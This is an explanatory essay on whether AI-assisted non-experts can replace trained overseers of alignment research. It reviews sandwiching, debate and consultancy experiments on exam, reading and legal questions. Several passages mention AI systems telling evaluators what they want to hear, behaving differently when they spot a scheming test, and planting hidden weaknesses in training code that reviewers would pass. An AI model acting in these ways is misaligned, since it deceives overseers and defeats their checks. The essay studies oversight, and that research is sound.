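# Can AI-Assisted Non-Experts Replace Trained Overseers of Alignment Research?

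## What an alignment overseer does and what it would mean to replace one

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. Developers train today's systems partly by having people compare outputs and choose the ones they prefer, then shifting the system towards outputs of that kind. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. They often cannot find all the flaws in a large program or a scientific paper, and a system may then learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, acknowledged this limit of its main training method in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge well alone are called scalable oversight.

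The same difficulty arises in alignment research itself. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the main reason for handing that research to AI systems. AI may soon speed up the development of more capable AI, and the work of making those successors safe will fall behind if it still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few. Developers have begun to do this. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of the company's Claude model proposed ideas for a training problem, ran the experiments, analysed the results and shared their findings with one another. An AI agent that does this work is called an automated alignment researcher. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them, and that people would still have to inspect both the results and the methods.

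Few people know how to do that inspection. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field without many experts who can give feedback on research. One hope is that people without the training could do the job with AI help.

An overseer is a person who directs AI-produced research or judges whether others can rely on its results. A non-expert lacks the subject knowledge to judge the task at hand unaided, so a physicist is a non-expert on contract law. Substitution would mean that AI-assisted non-experts reach the judgements trained overseers would reach, reliably enough that nobody needs the trained overseers. An experiment can show that AI help improves non-experts' judgement without settling the much stronger claim that they can replace trained overseers.

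### The overseer's work

Suppose a group of AI agents reports a new training method that halves how often a model lies in a set of honesty tests. Someone had to decide beforehand that those tests were worth improving on. Now someone has to check the experiment, for instance whether the comparison model was otherwise trained the same way, and work out whether the new model has become more honest or has learned to recognise the tests. Finally, someone has to weigh the result alongside dozens of others, some reassuring and some not, to judge whether the next model is safe.

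*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), sketches how automation might begin, with people doing this kind of work. AI agents try to improve models' scores on measures of alignment, build test environments and monitor models for bad behaviour. People set the targets and broad directions. They also judge how far a finding holds outside the experiment that produced it, whether a model that scores better on a measure has also improved in the property it is meant to capture, and whether the experiments cover enough of the situations that matter. From all this they assemble an overall safety assessment of how likely a new AI system is to be misaligned.

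To answer these questions, alignment researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out whether it does harm. They then judge what the stand-ins imply about the real case. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear success criteria and that competent people may disagree about them.

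Overseers also don't see every judgement call. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a transcript and how to present what it found. An overseer who sees only the final report relies on those choices. At a later stage of automation in the same sketch, agents invent new research programmes and measures and increasingly write the safety assessments too, while people evaluate the outputs, steer and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. Overseers then have more research to judge, and they have done less of it themselves.

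### Subject knowledge, skill with arguments and research judgement

Overseeing alignment research takes subject knowledge, skill at judging arguments and research judgement, and a person may be good at one and poor at another. Subject knowledge covers facts and techniques, such as how developers train language models or what a statistical test assumes. Skill at judging arguments means following a chain of reasoning, noticing where a conclusion goes beyond its evidence and not being swayed by confident prose. Research judgement in alignment means being able to tell which experiments bear on whether a model is safe, and how those experiments can go wrong.

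An example from Bowkis and colleagues shows why an overseer needs more than skill at programming and at judging arguments. They imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming, which is the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, and saves it as scheming_test.py, a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A good programmer could find no bug in the code, and a good critic of arguments could find no gap in the write-up, which need not mention the file name. To see that the name may have spoiled the experiment, a reviewer has to know that models can pick up on such clues and may behave differently when they do. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

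The hope that non-experts can oversee alignment research rests mostly on their skill at evaluating arguments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) distinguished this skill from knowledge and wrote that it might carry over from one domain to another, though expertise often doesn't. They took as their example the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. These "superforecasters" owed their accuracy to particular habits of thought, which improved with practice, and they did better still in teams. Ordinary forecasters also did better one to two years after a brief training in probability. Irving and Askell wanted a similar search for "superjudges". They said it would have to establish how well a randomly chosen person judges, whether a filter can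 find good judges without an independent source of truth, whether their ability carries over to new domains, and whether training helps.

Irving and Askell posed these as open questions, and one of their informal trials shows what can go wrong. An honest debater and a dishonest one argued over a problem in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected a simple mistake. In a second debate, they fixed the problem by letting the judge ask questions throughout. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but this one clearly shows how missing subject knowledge can keep someone from reasoning well without their noticing.

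Bowkis and colleagues suggest improving oversight by selecting and training judges and giving them better interfaces. They expect these measures to be insufficient for the hardest alignment tasks because human judgement is itself limited, a concern that applies to trained overseers as much as to anyone else. Carlsmith observes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and asks by whose standard an AI's work would count as top-level. Such disagreement makes it hard to measure whether non-experts could replace trained overseers. To score a judge, an experimenter needs a ground truth, the answer that the experiment treats as correct. A textbook can often supply one for questions of subject knowledge, but the best available standard for research judgement may be the verdict of trained overseers, which is usable only where they agree.

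### The argument for substitution

The optimistic case consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging a piece of research is easier than producing it.
2. AI help lifts the judgements of non-experts close to those of experts.
3. Both of these hold for open-ended alignment research, as well as for questions with known answers.
4. Therefore an organisation that automates alignment research needs fewer trained overseers, or can train them late, when the AI systems are already doing the research.

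Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent AI, is a well-known advocate of the claim that judging is easier. OpenAI's 2022 plan, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, called the evaluation of alignment research ["substantially easier than producing it"], especially with AI assistance. Leike defended the idea at length that December and repeated it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, where he applied it to many tasks "including alignment research". In a talk on *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he concluded that a human who steps into the evaluator's role has an easier job. But the OpenAI plan gave that role to trained human researchers, who would spend more and more of their effort reviewing what AI systems produce. It did not propose to manage without them.

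The boldest claim about helping non-experts oversee AI comes from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), who wrote in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that if their line of research succeeds, it will produce a technique that justifies enough confidence in human oversight that "we will no longer need the experts". That was the aim of the research programme, and their own experiment was a first step. In it, people with a chatbot's help did better on exam and reading questions than the chatbot alone or the same people without it. OpenAI similarly reported that written criticisms from a model raised the number of flaws people found in summaries by 50% on average, though this result doesn't show how many an expert would have found. The company also warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases or errors in the assistant.

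Carlsmith is most doubtful about lay judges when the work is open-ended research. He asks whether a large team of workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could evaluate a new piece of string theory. He thinks they seem badly placed to do so, even if somebody splits the task into small parts and they listen to AI systems debate the relevant points. He does think that checking research at the level of the best human experts is substantially easier than checking superhuman research. He is also more hopeful about alignment work that experiments can test than about conceptual work, which people have to judge mostly by thinking it over.

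The conclusion about staffing goes beyond all these statements. A remark by Leike in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, comes closest. He said his new team particularly wanted machine-learning researchers and engineers who had not worked much on alignment, because he saw a lot of scope for them to contribute. Such recruits lack alignment experience but know the technical subject well, so hiring them fits the idea that research judgement can come later but doesn't support the idea that subject knowledge can.

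### Is judging easier than producing?

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, collected evidence from many fields that evaluating work is easier than doing it. In mathematics and computing, a large class of problems have solutions that are easy to check and, most computer scientists believe, hard to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play. Buyers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one, and employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes.

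Leike's most relevant case is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimated that writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews together take about twelve. Yet when separate committees considered the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% is better than chance, but by less than it first appears. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, because people with the same training can share the same blind spots. And these reviewers are themselves researchers in the field. Leike's example of non-experts judging research counts against replacing experts with them. He writes that non-experts typically make decisions about public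 research funding, and that a lot of low-quality work gets funded.

Leike himself gave counterexamples to the principle. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He granted that his evidence does not imply that the principle holds for alignment research, but he thought it strongly suggested that it does.

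A more general objection is that the examples of checking being easier than doing come from a biased sample. People organise contests around things that spectators can judge and delegate work whose results they can check, so they rarely encounter work that is hard to check. In computer science, for example, anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine whether every program will stop. The programmer can choose an easy case, while the checker must handle any program. Peer review looks easier than writing partly because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every flaw, and few reviewers would call it easier if one missed flaw could be disastrous.

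Defenders of the principle have a good answer to part of this. A checker need not settle every case and can send back work that is hard to follow, asking for something plainer. Leike argues that when code rests on a model's unexplained hunch and the AI assistant points out that evidence is missing, people should reject the code, even if that means losing some code that would have worked. AI systems can also point out flaws that are hard to find but may be easy to confirm once pointed out. This answer helps non-experts less than experts, though, because a checker has to notice that something is wrong before sending work back. People who know little about a field tend to miss errors, and they cannot correct errors by trial and error if they never notice them.

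Leike warned that work built to deceive may be far harder to evaluate than honest work. He gave the example of an AI system that plants a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training. An evaluator who has never heard of the trick will pass the code. Carlsmith explains that review among colleagues makes evaluation look easier than it would be in such cases, because people judge a product partly by what they know about how it was made. A detective believes a long, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, so the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers of human research usually have good reason to think the author was trying to get things right, and such reason may be harder to find with an AI.

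The principle that research is easier to judge than to produce does not show that non-experts can replace expert overseers. It compares two tasks for the same person, who can judge a paper more easily than they could write it. Replacing an overseer requires a non-expert to reach the same verdict as the expert. Even if everyone finds judging easier than producing, non-experts could still be far worse judges than experts.

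### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

The standard way to study that distance is an experiment called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into a research plan. The name refers to the model's position between non-experts, who are less capable at some task, and experts, who are more capable, at least when the model is used in the ordinary way. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. The model has most of what the task requires but is unreliable. The experts can judge the task properly but take no part until the end.

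Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with a case from Cotra. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any clinician, along with a good deal of outdated and debunked material. People without medical training must try to get only appropriate advice from it, without consulting clinicians or medical books. They might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay consistent and come with reasonable evidence. When they are satisfied, clinicians examine the outcome and compare it with what a model achieves under the clinicians' own careful supervision. If it falls short, the researchers revise the technique and try again. The goal is a technique that works on the first attempt, since in real use no expert would check the results for mistakes.

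Experiments often simplify this arrangement. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they replaced the expert evaluators with questions that had known answers. Both shortcuts make a study cheaper, but the second means the study doesn't directly measure what an expert would have achieved, which is half of the comparison needed to judge substitution. Bowkis and colleagues recommend the full arrangement for tasks closer to alignment research, using problems that domain experts can supervise easily but non-experts cannot. They also suggest giving non-experts and AI agents research problems that others solved after the model's training cutoff. They listed both as future research in May 2026.

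Two procedures recur in the experiments, debate and consultancy. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Irving and Askell give the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have thought of all this but can follow it, and the hope is that telling the truth is the most convincing strategy. In consultancy, which researchers use as a comparison, one AI argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it without an opponent to expose bad arguments. Irving and Askell thought that debate might improve the conclusions of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen those of judges below it. They called this only an intuition,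 but if it is right, a procedure that works with trained judges may fail with untrained ones.

### Four tests of substitution

To replace a trained overseer, an AI-assisted non-expert would have to do better than a similar person without AI, since otherwise the assistance adds nothing. They would also have to beat the deference baseline, which is the accuracy a judge would get by always accepting the AI's answer, to show that human judgment contributes something. Their results would have to come close to an expert's, and they would have to catch the AI's errors, which is the reason for having an overseer.

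A single score cannot cover all four, as an invented example shows. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. Three judges each accept or reject every answer, earning a point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Errors caught (of 25) | Score | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 75 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Seldom disagrees | 71 | 5 | 76 | 20 |
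| Often disagrees | 56 | 20 | 76 | 5 |

The judge who seldom disagrees has beaten the deference baseline by one point. That judge overruled the AI nine times, was right in five of them, which is about chance, and missed 20 of the AI's 25 errors. Now suppose that the same person scores 55 without help and that an expert scores 95. AI help has then closed 21 of the 40 points between them, just over half the gap, but the person could have gained 20 of those 21 points by accepting everything the AI wrote.

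The baseline also depends on the procedure. If the experimenters make a consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always accepts will score 50, so beating 50 is a modest achievement. A debate offers the judge two answers, so the fair comparison is with the answer the AI gives when asked directly. Trained overseers would have AI help too, so an unaided expert's score may be too low a standard.

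The two judges who score 76 would make very different overseers. The one who often disagrees rejects about a quarter of the sound answers, so a research programme that relied on this judge would waste a good deal of work. The one who seldom disagrees would waste almost none, but would let four out of five errors through into the programme's later work.

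## Exam and reading questions answered with a chatbot's help

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the sandwiching proposal. They needed questions that had known answers but that most people and a chatbot would both often get wrong. Two existing sets of four-option multiple-choice questions met these needs.

One set, MMLU, tests academic and professional knowledge with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Many of the questions come from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The other set, *QuALITY*, tests reading comprehension. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read stories and articles several thousand words long and write questions meant to be hard to answer by skimming. Reading a whole story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but Bowman and colleagues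 allowed only five minutes per question.

The time limit made ordinary readers non-experts on the story, though they lacked only time. A commenter had suggested this shortcut under Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the post that proposed sandwiching.

### The participants and the procedure

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each set of questions. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. Each answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. The chatbot was a model that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. It had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

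Participants could ask the chatbot anything. On QuALITY, the chatbot had the full text of the story, but in both tasks participants had to give it the question themselves. They could also reset the conversation, which cleared the chatbot's memory of the exchange but left the transcript on the screen, so they could ask the same thing again and see whether the reply changed. They then chose an answer, rated their confidence, and saw the correct answer before moving on.

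One person in each group did far better than the others without help. In the MMLU group this person scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. In the QuALITY group the figures were 89% and 49%. The researchers left both people out of the results because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, and these two had beaten the model's best score on their own. They could not entirely rule out cheating, but suspected one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

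The exclusions follow from the design, but they leave only four people per task, whom the researchers chose after seeing their scores. Including everyone would have made the unaided averages about 63% and 57%. The remaining MMLU participants were also not typical members of the public. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that Mechanical Turk workers scored 34.5% on the test, compared with 25% for guessing.

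### How much of the gap the chatbot closed

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| "Expert" reference | 90% | 93.5% |

To get the chatbot's best result, the researchers had it reason through each question 20 times and kept the attempt that a separate model scored highest. On MMLU, they also showed it five solved examples first.

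People with the chatbot passed two of the tests for substitution. They did much better than they had alone, with gains of 18 and 28 points, and they beat the chatbot's best result by about ten points, so they were adding something to its answers. With only 100 questions, chance in which questions were picked could easily shift a score by about four points. This matters little for the gains over working alone, but it makes the lead over the chatbot less secure.

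The share of the gap between unaided people and the reference that AI help closed is

(assisted − unaided) / (reference − unaided).

For MMLU this share is (75.4 − 57.2) / (90 − 57.2), or about 55%. For QuALITY it is (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6), or about 63%. Bowman and colleagues published the averages used here but did not calculate these shares. By the same formula, the chatbot's best answers would have closed 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY without any human judgement. So on QuALITY, anyone who got the chatbot to perform at its best and accepted its answers would have achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement.

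The meaning of these percentages depends on the two reference figures, neither of which comes from experts judging the same questions. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile scores from real exam candidates where they could find them, such as 87% for US medical licensing exams. They made what they called an educated guess for the other subjects, and the combined estimate was 89.8%. No single person would score that well on all 57 subjects, so the figure is something like the score of a committee with a specialist in each.

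The QuALITY reference does come from real people, but they were not specialists. Pang and colleagues had three Mechanical Turk workers answer each of 367 questions with no time limit, and the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. These "experts" were ordinary readers with time to finish the story, and the chatbot replaced some of that reading time. We can't tell from this result whether a chatbot can replace years of training.

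Comparing individual participants with a majority of three is also uneven. Bowman and colleagues also combined their four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. The combined answers were right 78% of the time on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY with the chatbot, against 66% and 50% without it. By that measure, the chatbot closed about half the gap on MMLU and more than four-fifths on QuALITY. Pooling judges' answers helped a lot when they could all consult the same text, but rather little when the subject was unfamiliar.

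The experiment did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors people caught. What the chatbot wrote depended on what they asked, so there was no fixed answer to each question for them to accept or reject. A participant who got a question right may have corrected the chatbot, or may have asked in a way that led it to the right answer.

### Confident mistakes

With the chatbot, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU, where they got 75% right, and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY, close to their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues also measured the gap between people's stated confidence and their accuracy at each confidence level. With the chatbot, this gap doubled on MMLU, from 6 points to 12, but fell on QuALITY, from 17 points to 7.

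The combined answers were more worrying. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the four participants' combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but they were right on only 81% of these. About 16 of their 22 errors were on these questions. On QuALITY, they reached maximum confidence on 89 questions, which included about 11 of their 14 errors. An organisation that sent only the doubtful cases to an expert would have missed most of the mistakes. Part of the problem is that the formula for combining answers treats each person's confidence as separate evidence, even though four people who consulted the same chatbot may all have picked up the same mistake.

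One of the published conversations shows how careful questioning can fail. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. The participant first asked the chatbot to describe the experiment. They then reset the conversation and asked whether hands-off leadership had produced the most work. The chatbot said no, democratic leadership had. After another reset, they asked about authoritarian leadership, and the chatbot again said no. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian leadership.

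In their notes, participants recommended starting over and asking about each option separately. This exposes guessing, but it doesn't protect against a false answer that the chatbot repeats every time. The last reply did contain one small clue, because it credited "participative" leadership and ranked it above both democratic and authoritarian leadership. Someone who knew the subject would have found that odd, since "participative" is often just another word for "democratic".

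### The authors' own reservations

Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons not to rely on this method for more capable systems. Three concern the task. Real oversight rarely comes as unambiguous multiple-choice questions, and the participants did not use what they learned to retrain the model. Such questions are also common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on the task, but oversight matters most when a model does something unlike its training. A fourth reason is that asking a model questions may not draw out all the information it has.

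The authors also cautioned that removing the two best performers made it harder to see cases where the chatbot didn't help. Participants sometimes made highly confident judgements that were wrong because they knew too little to check a plausible claim. The authors thought this alone ruled out using the method where the stakes are high. They also acknowledged that showing the correct answers removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is knowing when your method has become reliable enough to use.

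Showing participants the correct answers matters more than the scores suggest. Participants improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so they did not improve steadily with practice. But they may have learned the most useful lessons within the first few questions. Their notes show that they came to trust the chatbot on historical facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They could work this out because they were given the answers. In the discussion of her proposal, Cotra had agreed with a commenter that no data from experts should enter the training process at all. People overseeing new research have no answer key, and would have to find out some other way where their assistant tends to go wrong.

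### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants did well partly because they questioned the chatbot skilfully. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation, at least for MMLU. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers on the rest.

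Their evidence is that longer conversations were associated with worse results. Participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.52 messages when they got an MMLU question right and 5.60 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent no messages. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of success, and people who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The difference was larger when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), the extended version of the reanalysis, gives averages of 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones.

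A rough calculation, which is in neither paper, estimates the score such a strategy could produce. Suppose that participants knew 43 of the 100 MMLU answers and guessed the other 57. A quarter of the guesses would be right, which gives their unaided score of 57. If they instead answered the same 43 themselves and took the other 57 answers from the chatbot, which is right 57% of the time, they would score between 75 and 76. The real participants scored 75.4. The close match is partly luck, because people half-know many things and the chatbot probably does worse than its average on questions that people find hard. Still, people could have reached a score like this without being able to tell the chatbot's good arguments from its bad ones.

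The strategy works only while people know things that the model gets wrong. In this example, the chatbot alone would have missed about 18 of the 43 questions that people could answer, and those 18 points are their whole advantage over it. A better model would miss fewer of them. If a later model gets 95 questions right and its five errors all lie outside what the person knows, a person who answers some questions unaided and accepts the model's answers to the rest will score 95, the same as someone who accepts every answer. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink in this way because future models are likely to have more complete factual knowledge.

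Non-experts overseeing alignment research would start close to that position, since by definition they lack the knowledge to judge the work unaided. Trained overseers could follow the same strategy and do better, because they would have more answers of their own. So if people succeeded on MMLU this way, the experiment gives little reason to think that training is unnecessary.

### Do hard questions simply take longer?

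Question difficulty could also explain the pattern in the transcripts. People ask the chatbot more when a question is hard, and they get more of the hard questions wrong. Even a participant who questioned the chatbot expertly would have had the longest conversations about the questions they were most likely to get wrong. The questioning may have prevented some wrong answers, but the averages would not show it.

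People also don't seem to have simply asked for the chatbot's answer and accepted it. That would take only one message, and they typically sent several before getting a question wrong, so they were evidently trying to check. Perhaps they checked and then deferred anyway, as the participant in the leadership example did, but that would mean their checking failed, not that they chose to skip it. A better test would compare people who had long and short conversations about the same question, or randomly assign limits on the number of messages. The 399 MMLU conversations also came from only four people, so they are weaker evidence than conversations with 399 different people would be.

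The QuALITY results help somewhat in deciding between these explanations. Participants sent almost exactly as many messages before right answers as before wrong ones (4.53 and 4.54), and there was no significant difference in the repeat with a stronger model either. Recchia and colleagues point out that participants couldn't already know the answers to questions about an unfamiliar story, so they couldn't rely on answering what they knew. If hard questions always led to longer conversations, the pattern should have appeared on QuALITY as well. Its absence supports their explanation, but only modestly, because the five-minute limit left people little room to spend longer on hard questions.

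QuALITY is also the better evidence that people can oversee a model on something they don't know. The participants had no prior knowledge of the material, yet they beat the chatbot's best result by ten points. According to their notes, they asked the chatbot for a quotation that supported the answer and then searched the story for it. When the chatbot only paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive word it had used, such as the name of a planet or a weapon. They found it less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent details or rely on weak hints in the text.

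This is real checking, and it did not take specialist training. It depended on having a source at hand that settled the matter and that the chatbot could not alter. Some alignment work is like this, such as checking a report's claim that a certain line appears in a log. Judging whether an experiment is evidence of how a model will behave after release is closer to the questions of interpretation, and there is no passage to search for.

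### The same kind of test with stronger models

Later studies support the worry about better models, though not always for the reason Recchia and colleagues gave. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People using OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than they had alone in nearly every subject, but worse than GPT-4o alone in four of the five. In physics, people who went straight to the model scored 84%, compared with 55% for people alone and 97% for the model alone. People using Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, showed no such loss. In physics they scored 67%, compared with 62% for the model alone.

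People usually lost these points because the chatbot hadn't given them the right answer, rather than because they overruled a correct one. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer on questions GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of them. Often the person had left out part of the question or asked a slightly different one, which was more likely because the study had disabled copying and pasting. Overseers who receive a finished report would face this problem only when they asked an AI assistant for help with the report, since someone who doesn't understand a subject may not know which details the assistant needs.

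One way to keep the benefit of human knowledge without requiring people to judge when to defer is to let a computer decide whose answer to use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this when fact-checking AI outputs. They chose between human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI was, and the combination was more accurate than either source alone.

Combining people's answers with a model's worked much less well on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people from Prolific on questions that included science problems, hard QuALITY questions and transcripts in which somebody might be lying. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions. It was wrong while the people's majority answer was right on only 8.9% of all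 questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The rules the study tried reached 69.3%, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions where the model was least confident, by showing them its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

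## Checking an AI's answers with web searches and AI guidance

In the exam-question studies, people could consult only the chatbot, so they had little to check its wrong answers against. Recchia and colleagues tested two remedies. In one experiment, the model also argued for the answer it had not chosen. In the other, people could search the web, and some also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

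Both experiments used two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of them correctly, so someone who always deferred to it would score 75% (the deference baseline), and someone who guessed would score 50%.

### Arguments for both answers

The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific, who each answered four questions, one from each subject. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. Participants first answered alone, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and answered again. The instructions taught them the questioning tactics that Bowman's participants had recommended. Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation.

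Participants working alone were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, those who had not read the arguments scored 69%, and those who had read them scored 73%. This difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The model itself scored 75%, which was significantly better than the first group and about the same as the second, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting all of its answers.

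Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong. They caught 72 of these errors, or 38%, when tossing a coin would have caught about half. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation. Another dozen came from slips, outside knowledge or people who had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all the errors, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Judging from the overall scores, participants also rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 right answers, which lowered their scores more than catching errors raised them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model skilled at deception.

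The paired arguments seem to have especially helped people catch the model's errors. In an unplanned analysis, people who read the arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong. If the whole gap between the groups came from those questions, the arguments raised the share of errors caught from about 30% to about 45%. They also made people trust the model's answers less in general. Someone who began at even odds would typically end up 74% sure of the model's answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without them.

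This experiment also gives some evidence on whether reasoning tests can identify good judges. Participants' accuracy correlated weakly with their scores on tests of numeracy (0.25) and formal logic (0.15), and had no clear link with their results on some trick questions or a long puzzle. Four questions are too few to measure anyone's ability well, so the true link may be stronger, but these tests would not have picked out reliable judges.

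### Twenty minutes of online research

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted more committed people, so they hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well in a trial version of the task. They paid them $17.50 a question for 48 questions spread over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be right, read a written answer by GPT-4, a stronger model, and revised their estimate. They knew the AI was usually, but not always, right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and gave a final estimate.

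Half of the participants also received six AI-written suggestions of things to look up. One question, for example, was which of two Lojban translations was better for a sentence about being able to do nothing but cry at a funeral. The AI had based its choice on the meaning of a single verb, and its most important suggestions were to look up that verb and the alternative.

Participants who had the AI's answer and the web were right 74% of the time, and those who also had the suggestions were right 73% of the time. Accepting every answer would again have scored 75%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the suggestions did significantly worse than those without. That disadvantage disappeared among the other 39, who had revised instructions and bonuses for right answers.

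People could partly tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since they moved further towards its answer when it was right. The suggestions did not improve this ability. Both groups moved equally far towards the AI's wrong answers, but the group with suggestions moved less far towards its right ones. That group also did not catch significantly more errors.

One reason may be that the suggestions came from the same model that had made the mistakes. For each of the twelve questions the model got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which suggestions would probably lead a non-expert to the right answer. Every question had at least one such suggestion, but on average only 39% of the suggestions qualified, and only 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. A participant with 20 minutes could easily spend them on the other suggestions, and seeing which ones to skip takes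 some knowledge of the subject.

Another ten people used only web searches and scored 73%, so the AI's answers seem to have barely helped the others. Scores varied far more among these ten, though. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had the AI's answers, and two got only 50% and 58%. People who mostly accept the same answers will get similar scores, so the AI may have helped weak researchers while holding back strong ones. The group had only ten people, who were not randomly assigned, so the results can't establish that.

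### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two biases could explain why research did so little to expose the AI's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from.

The AI was right three times out of four, so moving towards its answer on first reading it isn't necessarily a bias. But on the questions the AI got wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose again after 20 minutes of trying to check it. People who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, have lost some confidence in the wrong answers.

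Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many who found nothing against the AI's answer treated that as support for it. One of them, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another worked through the suggestions to see whether the research matched the AI's answer, and concluded that it did. But a wrong answer about the law can contain many true statements, and confirming them does little to show that the conclusion is right.

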